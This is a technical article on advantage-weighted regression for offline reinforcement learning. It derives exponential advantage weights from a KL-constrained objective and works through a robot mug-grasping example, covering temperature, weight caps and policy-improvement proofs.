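# Advantage-weighted regression: extracting a policy from offline data by exponential weighting

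## Learning from a fixed dataset

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from a numerical reward. AWR trains a model to imitate the actions in a record of past behaviour, giving more weight to those that seem to have worked out better than usual. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gave the method its present form, though the name and most of the parts are older.

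The method suits offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot try out actions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where treatment histories exist but a partially trained program cannot be allowed to treat patients in order to learn. Robotics and driving have a milder version of this problem, since every trial takes time and some cause damage.

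### A robot and three grips

Suppose a robot arm has to move a mug from a table to a shelf. The state, s, is where the mug is and how the arm is bent at a given moment. The action, a, is what the robot does next. It can wrap its fingers around the body of the mug, hook the handle, or pinch the rim. After each action, the world moves to a new state and the robot receives a reward, r, a number set by the task's designer. The reward is 1 when the mug reaches the shelf and 0 otherwise.

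The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r_0 + gamma r_1 + gamma^2 r_2 + ...

The discount, gamma, lies between 0 and 1. If gamma is 0.9 and a successful grip puts the mug on the shelf one step later, the return is 0.9 for a successful grip and 0 for a failed one.

A policy pi(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy that produced the dataset is the behaviour policy, mu. Suppose a human operator steered the arm by remote control, wrapping three quarters of the time, hooking one quarter of the time and never pinching.

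The action value Q(s,a) of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s, which is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions the policy takes there. The advantage is the difference between them, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).

| Grip | Operator's share | Chance of success | Q | Advantage |
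|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap the body | 75% | 50% | 0.45 | -0.09 |
| Hook the handle | 25% | 90% | 0.81 | +0.27 |
| Pinch the rim | 0% | 10% | 0.09 | -0.45 |

The state value is 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.54. Advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices, because V is the average value of those choices. They also depend on the policy. For an operator who always hooked, V would be 0.81 and wrapping would have an advantage of -0.36.

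The learner does not have this table. It has a list of transitions (state, action, reward, next state) and must estimate Q, V or A from them, usually with a neural network called the critic. One way to estimate the advantage of a recorded action is to subtract an estimate of V from the return that followed. That works on average, but a single return is noisy. A wrap that happens to succeed scores 0.9 - 0.54 = +0.36, more than the true advantage of hooking, although wrapping is the worse grip. In *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2023) cite the difficulty of telling good behaviour from lucky behaviour as a reason to learn value functions, which average over many outcomes, instead of just selecting the episodes that ended well.

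### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to use the operator's record is to copy it. Behaviour cloning ignores the rewards and trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the state. It maximises the average of log pi(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs, with every pair weighted equally.

With enough data, the robot ends up wrapping 75% of the time and hooking 25%, so its expected return is 0.54, the same as the operator's. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* that this objective does not distinguish good actions from bad ones. If experts and beginners took turns producing the dataset, the policy therefore acts like an expert some of the time and like a beginner the rest.

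In long tasks, the cloned policy can perform worse than the operator it copies. Small mistakes lead the robot into situations the operator never met, where the policy has no examples to follow and makes more mistakes. Levine and colleagues present a classical bound for the favourable case in which every label in the dataset is the optimal action. If the cloned policy errs with probability epsilon on states like those in the data, the best possible guarantee on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H^2 epsilon. If the learner could gather new states with its own policy and get correct labels for them, the guarantee would grow as H epsilon. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, those terms are 100 and 1, so the offline guarantee does not rule out a mistake at every step.

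Still, a learner can do better than the operator's average using the same recordings. Some of them show hooking, which has a higher return, and a policy that hooked every time would have an expected return of 0.81. A learner can also combine parts of different episodes. If one recording shows a clean approach and a fumbled grip, and another shows a clumsy approach and a perfect grip, a policy that takes the better half of each would outperform both. Prudencio and colleagues list this recombination, often called stitching, among the main reasons to prefer reinforcement learning to plain imitation.

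### Why Q-learning fails without new data

Q-learning is the standard way to aim past the behaviour policy. It estimates the action values of the best possible policy, and the robot then takes whichever action has the highest estimate. For each recorded transition from s to a next state s', the training procedure moves Q(s,a) towards the target

r + gamma max over a' of Q(s',a')

The target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, a technique called bootstrapping. The dataset supplies s, a, r and s', but a' comes from the maximum over all actions, including actions that nobody took in s'.

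In the example, no recorded reward constrains the network's output for pinching. Suppose the output is 1.2, more than any real return could be. Pinching then has the highest estimated value, so the finished policy pinches and drops nine mugs in ten. The error also spreads to earlier steps. The step before the grip, when the arm moves towards the mug, gets a target of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, although the best achievable value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. The next round of training passes the excess on to the step before that.

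Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, bound this accumulation with an inequality. The error of an action value after one round of training is at most the fresh error from that round plus gamma times the largest error among the actions available in the next state. A fresh error of 0.1 per round can thus build up to 0.1/(1 - gamma), which is 1 when gamma is 0.9 and 10 when gamma is 0.99. Kumar and colleagues expect fresh errors to be large for actions far from the training data, which they call out-of-distribution actions, because training never reduces those errors directly.

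The problem arises even if the network does not overestimate on average, because the maximum selects overestimates and passes over underestimates. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named it extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and noted that the errors can go either way. Neural networks add a feedback loop, which *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes. Because the networks are smooth functions, raising the value of one action also raises the values of neighbouring actions, possibly including the overestimated one that produced the high target.

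When actions are continuous, such as joint torques, there are far more actions missing from the data at which the learned Q can reach its maximum. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that recorded actions averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible size, while the actions that maximised the learned Q were almost always at the edge of the permitted range, well outside the region the data covered.

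A robot that learns by practice can correct these errors. If it overestimates the value of pinching the mug, it pinches, drops the mug and records a reward of 0, which lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even help in this setting, because they lead the robot to try actions it has not tried. A robot learning offline never gets this corrective experience, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the resulting build-up of error as the central obstacle.

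The clearest demonstration is an experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same stream of data. One agent chose the actions, while the other only learned from the recorded data and did much worse in every trial. When they instead trained an agent on a million steps from a trained expert, its actions soon departed from the expert's, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task. Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different algorithm trained on expert data from a simulated running robot. The actual returns were negative, while the estimated values were enormous. Enlarging the dataset did not help, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting as the explanation.

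The failure is common but not universal. Levine and colleagues cite work in which conventional methods did reasonably well on some kinds of dataset. They also cite a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice on the robot improved it considerably. Varied data may help, but it does not guarantee success. One of the Hopper datasets came from an agent that acted with heavy random noise for a million steps to cover many actions, and the value estimates were unstable on that dataset too.

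### Measuring how far a policy strays

If the trouble starts where the data end, an obvious remedy is to keep the new policy near the behaviour policy. That takes a measure of distance, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same actions,

KL(p || q) = sum over a of p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

It is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Let the new policy pi wrap and hook equally often, against the operator's 75% and 25%:

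KL(pi || mu) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) = -0.203 + 0.347 = 0.144

KL(mu || pi) = 0.75 ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 - 0.173 = 0.131

The two orders give similar values here, but when a probability is zero, one can be infinite while the other is finite. If pi always hooks, KL(pi || mu) is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, while KL(mu || pi) is infinite because the operator sometimes takes actions that pi never takes. If pi copies the operator 99% of the time and pinches the remaining 1%, KL(mu || pi) is only 0.01 nats, while KL(pi || mu) is infinite because the operator never pinches.

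A limit on KL(pi || mu) rules out actions that the behaviour policy never takes, but lets the learner drop recorded actions that turned out badly, because the divergence stays finite when it does. Both properties are desirable in offline learning. A limit on KL(mu || pi) instead makes the learner keep some probability on every action the behaviour policy takes, while allowing some on actions it never takes. Behaviour cloning uses this second divergence, since maximising the average log-probability of the recorded actions amounts to minimising KL(mu || pi).

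AWR uses both orders of the KL divergence, at different stages. Peng and colleagues first limit KL(pi || mu), averaged over the states in the data, and work out the ideal policy under that limit, called the target policy. They then fit a neural network to the target policy by minimising KL(target || pi). The second order is convenient because it turns into a weighted version of behaviour cloning, which needs only recorded actions. But it also makes the network cover everything the target policy does, and a network that can express only a single bell curve over actions will put the centre of the curve between two good options. If the operator hooked the handle sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right, the fitted policy may aim at the middle, where no recorded action lies.

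Keeping the new policy close to the behaviour policy also has drawbacks. Levine and colleagues give a bound under which a KL limit of epsilon on the actions keeps the distribution of visited states within a divergence of order epsilon/(1 - gamma)^2. At gamma = 0.99 that multiplies epsilon by 10,000, though they call the bound very loose in practice. They also warn that every policy near a poor behaviour policy may be poor. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a behaviour policy that acts almost at random. Its data may be rich enough to learn a strong policy, but any policy that must match its probabilities will also act almost at random. They prefer a support constraint, which only forbids actions that the behaviour policy would hardly ever take, to a density constraint like the one in AWR, which ties the new policy to the behaviour policy's probabilities.

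### The question and its history

Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions, so it cannot improve on the data. Q-learning is meant to improve on the data, but it relies on value estimates for actions the data do not cover. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) aims for a policy better than the data while using a learned value function only to evaluate recorded actions. It clones each of these actions with a weight of exp(A/lambda), where A is the action's estimated advantage and the constant lambda, called the temperature, sets how sharply the weights favour high advantages.

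Advantage-weighted regression grew out of robotics. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, showed that learning to control a robot arm from immediate rewards reduces to a regression in which each tried action is weighted by a transformed reward. A year later Neumann and Peters, in *Fitted Q-iteration by Advantage Weighted Regression*, replaced immediate rewards with advantages and used the weighted regression to avoid the maximum in Q-learning, so their algorithm evaluated the value function only at state-action pairs already seen. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, derived exponential weights by maximising the return under a KL limit that keeps the new policy's states and actions near the observed ones. Wang and colleagues used exponential advantage weights in MARWIL (monotonic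 advantage re-weighted imitation learning) to imitate historical records, including human replays of a commercial game. Peng and colleagues then recast the objective as improvement over the policy that generated the data, which brings the advantage into the weights directly, and extended the derivation to data from a mixture of earlier policies. They trained their critic on recorded returns, but many later versions train a Q-function by bootstrapping to make better use of old data, as described in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025).

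## How a closeness limit produces exponential weights

The exponential weights in advantage-weighted regression come from solving a constrained optimisation problem, which is to find the policy with the highest expected advantage among all policies within a set KL divergence of the behaviour policy. Peng and colleagues derive a formula for the solution, called the target policy, before they fit a network to it.

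### The objective and the limit

Write J(pi) for the expected return of a policy over a whole episode. The learner wants to maximise the improvement over the data, J(pi) - J(mu). An identity that Peng and colleagues take from Kakade and Langford expresses this improvement through the advantages of the behaviour policy:

J(pi) - J(mu) = sum over s of d_pi(s) × sum over a of pi(a|s) A(s,a)

Here d_pi(s) is the expected number of visits that pi makes to state s, with later visits discounted. The proof starts from the fact that the advantage of an action is the average of r + gamma V(s') - V(s), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Summing these terms along an episode, with each step discounted, cancels every V except the first, because each later V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the episode's return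 minus V at the starting state, which averages J(pi) - J(mu) over episodes.

Offline, d_pi is a problem. It depends on the policy that the learner is still looking for, and nobody can run that policy to see where it goes. Peng and colleagues therefore count states as the behaviour policy visits them, using d_mu in place of d_pi. For policies close to mu the substitute matches the true improvement to first order. For a policy that ends up in very different states it can be badly wrong, which is the reason for the limit on divergence:

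maximise: sum over s of d_mu(s) × sum over a of pi(a|s) A(s,a)

subject to: sum over s of d_mu(s) × KL(pi(.|s) || mu(.|s)) ≤ epsilon

and: the probabilities pi(a|s) add up to one in every state.

Peng and colleagues start by limiting how far the policy can move from the data in each state, then relax this to a limit on the average across states because they consider the per-state limit intractable. The average limit lets the policy move far from the data in a few states if it stays close in the rest.

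### Solving for the target policy

The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which folds each constraint into the objective with a multiplier attached:

L = sum over s of d_mu(s) × sum over a of pi(a|s) A(s,a) + lambda × (epsilon - sum over s of d_mu(s) KL(pi || mu)) + sum over s of alpha_s × (1 - sum over a of pi(a|s))

The multiplier lambda, which becomes the temperature, is the gain in expected advantage needed to justify one more nat of divergence. The multipliers alpha_s, one per state, make the action probabilities in each state sum to one.

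At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each pi(a|s) is zero. The derivative of p ln(p/q) with respect to p is ln(p/q) + 1, so the condition reads

d_mu(s) × (A(s,a) - lambda ln(pi(a|s)/mu(a|s)) - lambda) - alpha_s = 0

Dividing by lambda d_mu(s) and rearranging gives

ln pi(a|s) = ln mu(a|s) + A(s,a)/lambda - 1 - alpha_s/(lambda d_mu(s))

The last two terms are the same for every action in a state, so after exponentiating they become a constant factor, and the constant has to be whatever makes the probabilities add up to one:

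pi*(a|s) = mu(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/lambda) / Z(s)

Z(s) = sum over a of mu(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/lambda)

The exponential appears because the derivative of the KL divergence contains a logarithm, and a different measure of distance would give a different weighting function. *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the derivation and adds two details. The KL divergence is convex in the policy's probabilities, so the solution is a true maximum. And states that the behaviour policy never visits appear in neither the objective nor the limit, so the formula can simply leave mu in place there. (A reader who checks the algebra against Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Datasets*, will find the three lambda terms of the derivative with their signs reversed. Their final formula is nevertheless the one above.)

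### A state with three actions

Suppose a state has three actions, a, b and c. The behaviour policy takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their action values are 0, 1 and 2. The state value is 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.6, so the advantages are -0.6, 0.4 and 1.4.

At lambda = 1 the weights exp(A/lambda) are 0.549, 1.492 and 4.055. Multiplying them by the behaviour policy's probabilities gives 0.274, 0.597 and 0.406, which add up to Z = 1.28. Dividing by Z gives the target policy in the second row of the table. The third row shows the result of the same calculation at lambda = 0.25, where the weights are 0.091, 4.95 and 270.

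| Policy | a | b | c | Z | Expected Q | KL from mu (nats) | Effective sample fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy mu | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | | 0.60 | 0 | 100% |
| Target, lambda = 1 | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 61% |
| Target, lambda = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.068 | 0.930 | 29.1 | 1.93 | 1.95 | 12% |

The first quarter of a nat of divergence gives an improvement of 0.50, and the next 1.69 nats add another 0.83, so each additional nat gives less improvement as the policy moves away from the data. A policy that always took c would have an expected Q of 2 and a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Since c is the best recorded action, the limit would have no effect in this state for any epsilon above 2.30.

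Action b has an advantage of 0.4, so it is better than average, yet at lambda = 0.25 its probability drops from 40% to 7%. An action gains probability only if its weight exceeds Z, which means its advantage must exceed lambda ln Z, which is 0.84 here.

The last column gives the effective sample fraction, which is the square of the sum of the n weights divided by n times the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when all the weights are equal and 1/n when a single example holds all the weight. As the number of recorded visits to a state grows, the fraction tends to Z^2 divided by the mean squared weight, which is 1.63/2.69 = 61% at lambda = 1 and 845/7,323 = 12% at lambda = 0.25. At lambda = 0.25, a thousand visits to this state count as about 115 equally weighted examples, because nearly all the weight falls on an action that makes up a tenth of the data.

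*FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) shows that KL(pi* || mu) in a state is at most minus the natural logarithm of the effective sample fraction in that state. In the example, the bound is 0.50 nats where the actual divergence is 0.26, and 2.16 nats where it is 1.95. The bound is useful because it depends only on the weights.

### From the target policy to a weighted loss

The formula for pi* contains mu(a|s), which the learner usually does not know. This turns out not to matter, because of the order of the KL divergence that the learner minimises when it fits the network. Let pi_theta be the network's policy, with theta standing for its trainable parameters. In each state,

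KL(pi* || pi_theta) = sum over a of pi*(a|s) ln pi*(a|s) - sum over a of pi*(a|s) ln pi_theta(a|s)

Training cannot change the first sum, since theta does not appear in it. Substituting the formula for pi* into the second sum and averaging over states turns the problem into

maximise: sum over s of d_mu(s) × sum over a of mu(a|s) × [exp(A(s,a)/lambda)/Z(s)] × ln pi_theta(a|s)

The product d_mu(s) mu(a|s) is the frequency of the pair (s,a) in the dataset. Averaging over recorded pairs therefore computes the double sum, and the learner never has to estimate mu(a|s). It also needs no advantage for actions that mu never takes, because they have probability zero in the sum.

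Minimizing the KL divergence in the other direction would lose both benefits. KL(pi_theta || pi*) is the average of ln pi_theta(a|s) - ln mu(a|s) - A(s,a)/lambda over actions drawn from pi_theta, plus ln Z(s). Computing it would require a model of mu and the critic's estimates of A(s,a) for actions that may not appear in the data.

Nair and colleagues studied how such a model of mu affects a robot that first trains on old data and then continues by practice. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the behaviour models fitted the data increasingly poorly once new experience began to arrive. They attribute the slow improvement of methods that rely on these models to this poor fit. Their algorithm, AWAC (advantage weighted actor-critic), uses the weighted loss above with a bootstrapped critic. Wang and colleagues point out that weighted imitation can use data from an unknown source because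 it does not need the recorded policy's probabilities. Many other methods need them to compute the ratio pi/mu, which corrects for the difference between the learned policy and the recorded one.

This convenience depends on the objective containing only expected advantage and the KL limit. Sanokowski and colleagues add a bonus for randomness, scaled by tau, which online learners use to encourage exploration. Their weights then contain an extra factor, mu(a|s) raised to the power -tau/(tau + lambda), which disappears only when tau is zero. This causes no trouble in their setting because the learner collected the data with its own policy and therefore knows mu(a|s).

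Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021), in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of constraint implicit. The learner optimises an expression that contains no constraint but is the solution of a constrained problem. A weakness is that the limit applies to pi*, and the loss does not measure how far pi_theta is from mu. If the network cannot represent pi*, it can put probability on actions that pi* excludes.

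AWR avoids unseen actions in the policy step, and also in the critic if the critic is trained on recorded returns. AWAC's critic, however, bootstraps from actions the current policy would take in the next state, and some of those may be missing from the data.

When actions are continuous, the method can be literally a regression. If pi_theta is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the network's output m(s), then ln pi_theta(a|s) is a constant minus a multiple of (a - m(s))^2. Maximising the weighted log-probability is then weighted least squares, and the best output for a state is the weighted average of the actions recorded there. For some newer policies, ln pi_theta(a|s) cannot be computed, so they need a substitute for it.

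### The dropped divisor

The exact loss divides each weight by Z(s). Peng and colleagues leave the division out between one line of their derivation and the next, and Wang and colleagues and Nair and colleagues also train without it. The loss that remains is, up to a constant,

sum over s of d_mu(s) × Z(s) × KL(pi*(.|s) || pi_theta(.|s))

Each state's fitting error now counts in proportion to Z(s). Wang and colleagues derived this in 2018 and described it as imitating the same target policy under a different state distribution.

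The size of the effect depends on how much the advantages of the actions in a state differ. Where all actions are equally good, every advantage is zero and Z is 1. In the three-action state, Z is 1.28 at lambda = 1 and 29 at lambda = 0.25. Suppose one state in thirty is like the three-action state and the choice of action makes no difference in the other twenty-nine. At lambda = 0.25, that one state accounts for half the total weight.

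Dropping the divisor would not matter if the network could fit every state separately and exactly, since each state's error would go to zero whatever its multiplier. But a real network shares its parameters across states, so reducing the error in one state can increase it in another. Sanokowski and colleagues point out that dropping the divisor can then change both the direction of each training step and the policy that training settles on, even with unlimited data. They note that this shows the two objectives differ but does not show which one gives better policies.

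The lopsided version has some merit because it concentrates the network's capacity on states where the choice matters, but it also amplifies the critic's mistakes. If the critic rated action c at 2.5 instead of 2, with V adjusted to match, Z at lambda = 0.25 would rise from 29 to 165. This error of 0.5 would make the state almost six times as influential, and the extra influence would train the network toward the mistaken preference.

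Nair and colleagues report in their appendix that computing Z(s) explicitly made performance worse, so they ignored it. It is unclear whether the division itself did harm or only a poor estimate of Z(s). A dataset with continuous states rarely contains two actions from exactly the same state, so estimating Z(s) requires modeling mu and querying the critic at actions drawn from that model, both of which the weighted loss was built to avoid.

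*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) defends omitting Z(s) on different grounds. When A/lambda is small, exp(A/lambda) is close to 1 + A/lambda, and since advantages average zero under mu, Z(s) is close to 1. This holds, but the paper also notes that the policy then changes very slowly. The next term in the expansion of Z(s) is the variance of the advantages divided by 2 lambda^2. For the three-action state, where the variance is 0.44, adding that term gives Z of about 1.22 at lambda = 1, reasonably near the true 1.28. At lambda = 0.25 it gives 4.5, but the true value is 29. So Z is negligible when the weights barely depart from behaviour cloning, but people want to use the method with weights that depart further.

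Some implementations divide by the sum of the weights in each training batch, as *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes for AWAC. This does not restore Z(s), because it uses the same sum for all the different states in a batch.

### What the baseline does

Subtracting V(s) doesn't change the target policy. Using Q instead of A in the formula multiplies every weight in a state by the same factor, exp(V(s)/lambda), which Z(s) then cancels. But the loss omits Z(s), so using Q there would leave this factor in the weights.

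Suppose the three-action state has a second copy later in the episode, where every action is worth 1 more. The differences in value between a, b and c are the same in both copies. With Q in the exponent and lambda = 0.25, the later copy counts exp(4), or about 55, times as much in training, only because it is closer to the reward. With the advantage in the exponent, the two copies count equally. Peng and colleagues found that removing the baseline noticeably hurt performance, which is consistent with this example.

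Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of a state's overall value on Z(s), but Z(s) still varies with the spread in value between actions. With an exact V, Z(s) is at least 1, because the average advantage is zero and the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average.

The derivation extends to data from several policies, such as successive versions of an agent in training. The behaviour policy mu(a|s) is then a mixture of these policies, each weighted by how often it visited s. Peng and colleagues like this weighting because the closeness limit then ties the new policy to an old one only in states that the old one visited often. The correct baseline is the average of the policies' state values, weighted the same way. A single network trained by least squares to predict the recorded return from the state converges to this average.

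### One return in place of an average

The derivation assumes that A is the true advantage. Recorded returns give a learner only a noisy sample of it, and averaging the exponentials of noisy samples does not give the exponential of the true advantage.

In the mug example, the true advantages are -0.09 for wrapping, which succeeds half the time, and +0.27 for hooking, which succeeds nine times in ten. Estimating the advantage from a single return gives +0.36 for any success and -0.54 for any failure. At lambda = 0.25, a success gets a weight of 4.22 and a failure 0.12. The average weight is then 2.17 for wrapping and 3.81 for hooking, while the true advantages would give 0.70 and 2.94. Single returns therefore inflate the weight of wrapping, the riskier grip, about 3.1 times, and that of hooking about 1.3 times.

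The target policy should hook 58% of the time. Weighting by single returns raises the hook rate from the operator's 25% to only 37%, and the expected return is 0.58 instead of the 0.66 that the correct weights would give. The shift is in the right direction but too small, because single returns depend partly on luck.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that using one recorded return in place of an average over several past policies introduces this kind of bias, but they report that the estimator still worked well. They also reduce the noise by blending recorded returns with the value network's predictions. A learned Q, as in AWAC, avoids this problem but introduces bootstrapping errors.

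### Fixing the temperature or fixing the limit

In the derivation, someone chooses epsilon and lambda follows from it. The correct lambda for a given epsilon is the one that minimises

lambda × (epsilon + average over states of ln Z(s))

Some earlier methods, including relative entropy policy search, adjusted lambda during training to respect a chosen limit. Peng and colleagues found that a constant also worked and used 0.05 for all their tasks. Nair and colleagues used 0.3 for simulated manipulation and 1.0 for simulated locomotion, and noted that adapting lambda would require access to mu. Wang and colleagues penalize the divergence instead of limiting it, and a constant lambda is exact for that problem.

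The effect of a fixed lambda depends on the units of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the advantages grow tenfold, so lambda = 1 behaves as 0.1 did before. With a fixed epsilon, lambda would grow tenfold too and the target policy would stay the same. In *AWLS*, Tang, He and colleagues (2026), who train robot arms from demonstrations of mixed quality, describe this problem across tasks. Episode lengths and reward densities differ, so the same lambda gives nearly uniform weights on one task, as in behaviour cloning, while on another it puts nearly all of a batch's weight on one example. The weights can also exceed the largest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold, which at lambda = 0.05 happens for any advantage above about 4.4.

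The usual remedy is to rescale the advantages first. Wang and colleagues divide them by a running estimate of their typical size. Tang and colleagues rescale each batch so that its smallest advantage becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1, and use a temperature of 1/3 on every task. All weights therefore lie between 1 and e^3, or about 20, and Tang and colleagues prove that a batch of 256 keeps an effective sample size of at least 46, or 18%, however bad the critic is. This bound limits only how concentrated the weights are, so a critic that ranks actions wrongly still produces wrong weights. The rescaling also lets one extreme advantage stretch the range and flatten the weights of everything else in its batch.

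Sanokowski and colleagues set the effective sample fraction directly, for example to 65%. Their algorithm raises lambda when the average logarithm of the fraction falls below the logarithm of the target, and lowers lambda when it rises above. This is more like fixing epsilon, because the bound links the fraction to the divergence. But they compute the fraction from up to 16 actions sampled in each state. That is easy for a learner with access to the data-collecting policy, but hard when the data has only one recorded action per state.

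Nair and colleagues set a limit for each state, which strictly calls for a separate multiplier lambda in each, but they use one constant for all states. *Train Once, Get a Family* (2023) instead derives a temperature that varies with the state, arguing that the quality of recorded behaviour varies a lot from state to state. It also proves that with suitably chosen per-state limits, the best achievable value is no lower than under an average limit. The result depends on that choice of limits, because one can always recover the average-limit solution by setting each state's limit to that solution's divergence there. If the per-state limits have to average to the same epsilon, they cannot do better on the objective above, since any policy that satisfies them also satisfies the average limit. Any gain has to come from a larger total allowance, or from the ways in which a real critic and network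 depart from the derivation.

### Capping the weights

Even with a sensible temperature, a few weights can be large enough to destabilise training. Peng and colleagues cap the weights at 20. They present the cap as a numerical safeguard, but it also changes the target policy.

In the three-action state at lambda = 0.25, the cap cuts the weight on c from 270 to 20. The policy then takes a, b and c with probabilities of about 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50, and its expected Q drops from 1.93 to 1.49. The benefits are that the divergence from mu falls from 1.95 to 0.86 nats, the effective sample fraction rises from 12% to 33%, and the state's multiplier Z falls from 29 to 4.

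At very low temperatures, the cap removes the differences in weight between the better actions. With lambda = 0.05, any advantage above 0.15 reaches the cap, so b and c both get a weight of 20 and a gets practically nothing. The policy then copies b and c in their original proportions, 80% and 20%, for an expected Q of 1.20. With the cap in place, lowering the temperature from 0.25 to 0.05 makes the policy worse. With a fixed cap, lambda therefore moves the method between three regimes: behaviour cloning at high temperatures, graded weights at intermediate ones, and a filter that keeps only actions with positive advantage at very low ones.

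### The algorithm

For a fixed dataset, the method comes to a few lines:

```
inputs: dataset D, temperature lambda, weight cap w_max

repeat:
    draw a batch of (s, a, R) from D      # R = return recorded after taking a in s
    update V to reduce (R - V(s))^2

repeat:
    draw a batch of (s, a, R) from D
    A = R - V(s)                          # or Q(s,a) - V(s), with a learned Q
    w = min(exp(A / lambda), w_max)       # a constant: no gradient flows through it
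    update pi to increase w * log pi(a|s)
```

Setting every w to 1 turns the second loop into behaviour cloning. Peng and colleagues also use the method online, alternating the two loops and adding about 2,000 new steps of experience to the dataset each time. Mu then shifts as newer data enters the dataset. A larger dataset makes mu shift more slowly, which limits each policy update more. The designer can therefore control the size of updates through the size of the dataset as well as lambda.

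The code also departs from the derivation by sampling batches uniformly from the data, whereas the state distribution d_mu discounts later visits. Peng and colleagues found uniform sampling simpler and effective, and Wang and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that discounted sampling usually did worse.

An implementation can also use the weights to choose which examples to load, then train on them with an unweighted loss. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes this because the batch-normalised weighted loss is biased and has higher variance than sampling from the weighted distribution. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning robot system for folding garments, does it to save computation. The system clips each advantage to between -2 and 2 and samples each video frame with probability proportional to the exponential of the clipped value,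 so the best frames are about 55 times as likely to be drawn as the worst. As a result, it spends almost no time decoding bad frames.

If we sample recorded state-action pairs in proportion to exp(A/lambda), state s appears in proportion to d_mu(s) Z(s), and the actions sampled within that state follow the target policy.

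## Proofs that the new policy improves on the dataset

The target policy pi* maximises only an approximation of the true objective, because the derivation weights states by how often the behaviour policy mu visits them. Showing that the return of pi* exceeds that of mu requires a separate proof. With exact advantages, the proof is short and holds for every temperature. The guarantee is weaker when the critic makes errors, and weaker still when a network only approximates pi*.

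### The exact case

In each state, the ratio pi*(a|s)/mu(a|s) equals exp(A(s,a)/lambda)/Z(s), which rises with the advantage. The target policy therefore shifts probability from worse actions to better ones, and its expected advantage cannot fall below mu's, which is zero. Taking logarithms of the ratio gives the size of the gain:

A(s,a) = lambda × [ln(pi*(a|s)/mu(a|s)) + ln Z(s)]

Averaging both sides over the actions of pi* gives an expected advantage of lambda KL(pi* || mu) + lambda ln Z(s). Averaging over the actions of mu gives 0 = -lambda KL(mu || pi*) + lambda ln Z(s), so ln Z(s) is KL(mu || pi*). Together,

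sum over a of pi*(a|s) A(s,a) = lambda × [KL(pi* || mu) + KL(mu || pi*)]

In the three-action state at lambda = 1, the two divergences are 0.26 and 0.24. Their sum, 0.50, equals the rise in expected Q from 0.60 to 1.10. At lambda = 0.25, the divergences are 1.95 and 3.37, and the gain is a quarter of their sum, 1.33. The gain is zero only if mu's actions in that state are all equally good.

The policy improvement theorem extends this from one decision to the whole episode. If the new policy's actions have an average Q of at least V(s) in every state, where Q and V are mu's value functions, then the new policy's value is also at least V(s) in every state. When the new policy chooses the first action and mu chooses the rest, the expected return is at least V(s) by assumption. When the new policy also chooses the second action, the expected return does not fall, because the assumption holds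 in whatever state the first action led to. Repeating this replaces mu at more and more steps, and discounting shrinks the contribution of the steps that remain to zero.

The identity for J(pi) - J(mu) from the previous section, known as the performance difference lemma, turns the inequality into an amount:

J(pi*) - J(mu) = sum over s of d_pi*(s) × lambda × [KL(pi* || mu) + KL(mu || pi*)]

The same improvement formula appears in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020), which studies an online method. When that method's entropy bonus is set to zero, its exact update is the formula for pi*. The states in the improvement formula are those that pi* visits, which nobody has observed, but the proof still holds because no state contributes a negative amount.

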